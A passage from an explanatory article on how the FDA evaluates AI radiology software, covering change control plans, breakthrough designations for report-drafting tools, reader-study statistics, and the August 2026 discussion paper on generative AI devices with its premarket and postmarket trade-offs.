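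Finally, the petition left each manufacturer to judge its device's risk and decide how much monitoring was proportionate, and it gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans. This flaw would have been easier to fix than the problem of invisible errors.

### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA suggested that makers pursue some of the same aims through predetermined change control plans. A company submits a plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

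Suppose a company sells CADe software for lung nodules. Its plan might allow it to retrain the algorithm on more images, as long as sensitivity on a protected test set falls by no more than two percentage points and false marks do not increase. The plan would not allow the company to launch a separate product for bleeding in the brain. Harrison.ai wanted to release new products, so the alternative meets only part of its request.

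The two-point limit in this example is a non-inferiority margin, so accuracy could decline over successive updates unless the company compares each one with the version the FDA originally reviewed. The company should also refresh the test set between updates.

### Software that drafts whole reports

The FDA has granted Breakthrough Device Designation to two companies' software that drafts reports for radiologists to edit. Aidoc's First Read drafts text from chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced the designation in November 2026 for its software, which also uses earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history.

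The FDA grants breakthrough designation to devices that might improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more contact with FDA staff and priority in the review. Harrison.ai states in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its drafting software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared it. Designation requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, so it does not establish that the software's drafts are accurate or that radiologists do better with them. Harrison.ai adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have reached authorisation, although two of its own four breakthrough devices have. Many of the other 84% may still be in development, so they should not all be counted as failures.

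The company also reported that a draft cut reporting time by 49% (interval 43% to 54%) in a pilot reader study, and that the drafts contained, on average across 14 kinds of finding, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second result is the same kind of evidence that R2 had for the ImageChecker in 1998. If a radiologist catches 90 of 100 abnormalities, a draft that includes 63% of the other ten could raise the total to about 96. That assumes the radiologist accepts every correct addition and never drops one of the original 90 because the draft left it out. The time saving is also weak evidence on its own, because a radiologist who signed every draft without reading it would save the most time. It needs to be reported with an error rate from the same readings.

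Some tools that write report text may not need clearance. A news report quoted by Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) suggests that a change in FDA policy could allow generative AI to summarise a radiologist's own findings without FDA review. First Read and Harrison.ai's software analyse the image itself, so they remain under FDA regulation.

### Why a report is hard to score in a reader study

An MRMC study becomes difficult when the software's output is free text, not simply when it uses a foundation model. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software uses a foundation model but marks four kinds of finding, so a study can count hits and false marks in the usual way.

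A chest X-ray report can cover dozens of findings, but an AUC describes only one yes-or-no question. To analyze each finding separately, a company would need enough positive cases of every one. If it tested 14 findings and the software had no effect on any of them, a 5% error rate per test would give about a 51% chance of at least one falsely significant result, assuming the tests are independent. If it had to show an improvement on all 14, with 80% power for each, its chance of success would be about 4% under the same assumption.

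Two different reports on the same scan can also both be correct, as when one radiologist writes "no acute abnormality" and another lists six normal structures. Reporting a collapsed lung on the wrong side, however, is far worse than omitting an old rib fracture, so someone has to judge which differences matter. Those judges will sometimes disagree, which adds uncertainty that the ordinary MRMC calculation leaves out.

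Generative software can also produce a different draft each time it analyses the same image. If a company tests N cases and generates R drafts for each, the variance of the measured accuracy is:

Variance = (V_case + V_run / R) / N

V_case measures how much the chance of a correct draft varies from case to case, and V_run measures how much correctness varies between drafts of the same case. Suppose 90% of drafts are correct, V_case is 0.06 and V_run is 0.03.

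| Cases | Drafts per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |

Extra drafts take almost no effort to generate, but here they improve the estimate less than extra cases do. They are still worth generating because they show which patients could get either a right or a wrong draft by chance.

In a reader study, the simplest approach is to store one draft per case and show it to every reader. The confidence interval then applies only to readers' performance with those drafts, much as a fixed-reader analysis applies only to the readers in the study. The company could instead generate a new draft of each case for each reader, and the result would then include the variation between drafts.

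An MRMC study is still possible. Radiologists could report the same cases with and without drafts, and experts who don't know which reports began as drafts could count the serious errors in the final versions. Researchers could then use the Obuchowski-Rockette method to analyse the number of errors per report. The hard parts are agreeing on what counts as serious and finding enough cases, since serious errors should be rare.

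### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper covers far more than radiology and contains 26 questions for the public. It is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA states on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it is not proposing a policy or setting out the evidence it expects in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

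According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA starts from the view that tests designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. The agency suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington points out that the FDA has not matched the levels of risk to amounts of evidence or to the three existing device classes.

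The FDA loosely models premarket testing on the way doctors qualify, starting with benchmarking, which resembles an exam. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, which cover safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different conditions and, for software that carries out tasks by itself, safe planning. One element would test for variation between drafts by using repeated runs and reworded inputs. The company would test the finished device, because a foundation model's score can change once a developer adds prompts, restrictions and a user interface.

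The second part is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five approaches. The last two columns apply them to software that drafts chest X-ray reports.

| Approach | How it might work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Generate drafts for past X-rays with confirmed findings | No patient's care depends on the draft |
| Shadow deployment | Generate drafts for current patients but hide them from radiologists | Does not test how radiologists respond |
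| Standardised patient interactions | Actors play patients, which suits a chatbot | Little use for software that reads images |
| Clinician adjudication | Experts judge the output on real cases | Experts may disagree or share a mistake |
| Prospective study | Radiologists use the drafts on new patients | Slow and expensive if serious errors are rare |

A prospective study would not always be necessary. An MRMC study on archived images would fit best under retrospective evaluation, and it would fill part of the gap in that row because it shows what radiologists do with the drafts.

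### As good as which clinician?

Where an output has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". A panel has time to discuss each case and will usually do better than one radiologist in routine practice. If the panel's consensus is also the reference standard, the software can never outperform the panel, because any disagreement counts as the software's error.

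A median clinician is a more realistic comparator but harder to measure, because a small group of readers may not represent the profession. About half of radiologists are better than the median, so software that matched it would still produce worse drafts than many of its users would write themselves. A non-inferiority margin would also be difficult to set for a report, because errors range from a misspelt word to a missed tumour.

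For drafting software, a better comparison is between radiologists with drafts and radiologists without them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA notes that the right unit to test may be the human-AI team, and asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would get if the device did not exist. That care would be an unaided reading in a hospital with a radiologist on duty, but may be a delayed one in a hospital where scans wait until morning.

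### The open question on sample size

The FDA acknowledges that some of these studies may not have traditional effectiveness endpoints, and asks how companies should then choose endpoints and sample sizes. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, expects sample size to be the main challenge. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz also makes the more basic objection that the FDA does not discuss how developers should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary.

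Showing that rare errors stay below a limit takes many cases. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, the company would need about 1,300 cases for 80% power to show that the rate is below 2%. Even if a smaller study found no serious errors in 300 drafts, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%.

Experts would otherwise have to check all those drafts, so Innolitics suggests letting a language model do most of the grading, with clinicians checking a sample. The FDA seems open to this if the grading model is independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's underlying model. Innolitics, which helps companies get such products cleared, has promoted the idea since 2024. Its proposal includes audits in which the grader must be right more than 95% of the time.

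An accuracy of 95% is far too low for measuring rare errors. If 1% of drafts have a serious error and the grader is wrong about 5% of both good and bad drafts, the estimated error rate will be 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of the flagged drafts will have no serious error. Clinicians could correct the estimate by reviewing every flagged draft and a random sample of the rest. That sample would have to be large, because missed errors would be very rare among the drafts the grader passes.

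### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale, in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It says the company could monitor the device by repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watching for drift as patients, data or the underlying model change.

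Innolitics strongly favours reducing premarket testing in exchange for later monitoring. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. It also argues that monitoring would catch problems nobody could have predicted. The argument is stronger for generative devices, because the supplier of the foundation model may update it without the device maker's involvement, and earlier reader study results would then apply to a version that no longer exists.

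The objection is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, and may find them slowly. Suppose a hospital drafts 100,000 reports a year, clinicians carefully review 1% of them, and an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%. Reviewers would check about 83 drafts a month and find one or two serious errors, up from about one. After a year, they would have about a 70% chance of showing that the rate had risen. By then the software would have written about 1,000 additional drafts with a serious error, and patients would depend on radiologists to catch them. Running a fixed benchmark on the day of the update could reveal the problem much sooner, but only if it included the kinds of case on which the software had got worse.

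In its April letter, the FDA gave the limits of monitoring after sale as one reason for refusing Harrison.ai. That refusal is compatible with the August idea. Harrison.ai wanted to skip the review of later products, whereas under the August idea the FDA would still authorise each device and could examine the monitoring plan first. But both proposals face the problem of errors that nobody can see without a biopsy or follow-up.

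Lenz doubts that much will change. The FDA has already said, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, that data collected after sale can settle some remaining questions, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Outside radiology, a bolder FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, and one participant offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reported.

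### The comments and what has followed

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In its letter of 19 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported judging devices by how independently they operate and by the consequences of an error. It warned that rules that were too strict or too lax could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

Doctors' and hospitals' groups were more concerned with who would do the work. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Developers can repeat a benchmark by themselves, but only hospitals have the biopsy results and follow-up scans that show whether a draft was right. The American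 College of Radiology had already told the FDA in February that nobody pays practices for such work. Unless developers or insurers pay for it, the FDA could accept weaker evidence before sale under the proposed trade and then not get the stronger evidence afterwards.

By early December 2026 the FDA did not appear to have issued draft guidance after the paper. Covington warned that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. Individual decisions may set precedents sooner, as they did for triage software and change control plans. The first clearance of a product like First Read would show which comparator, endpoint and number of cases the FDA accepted, if the public summary included them.
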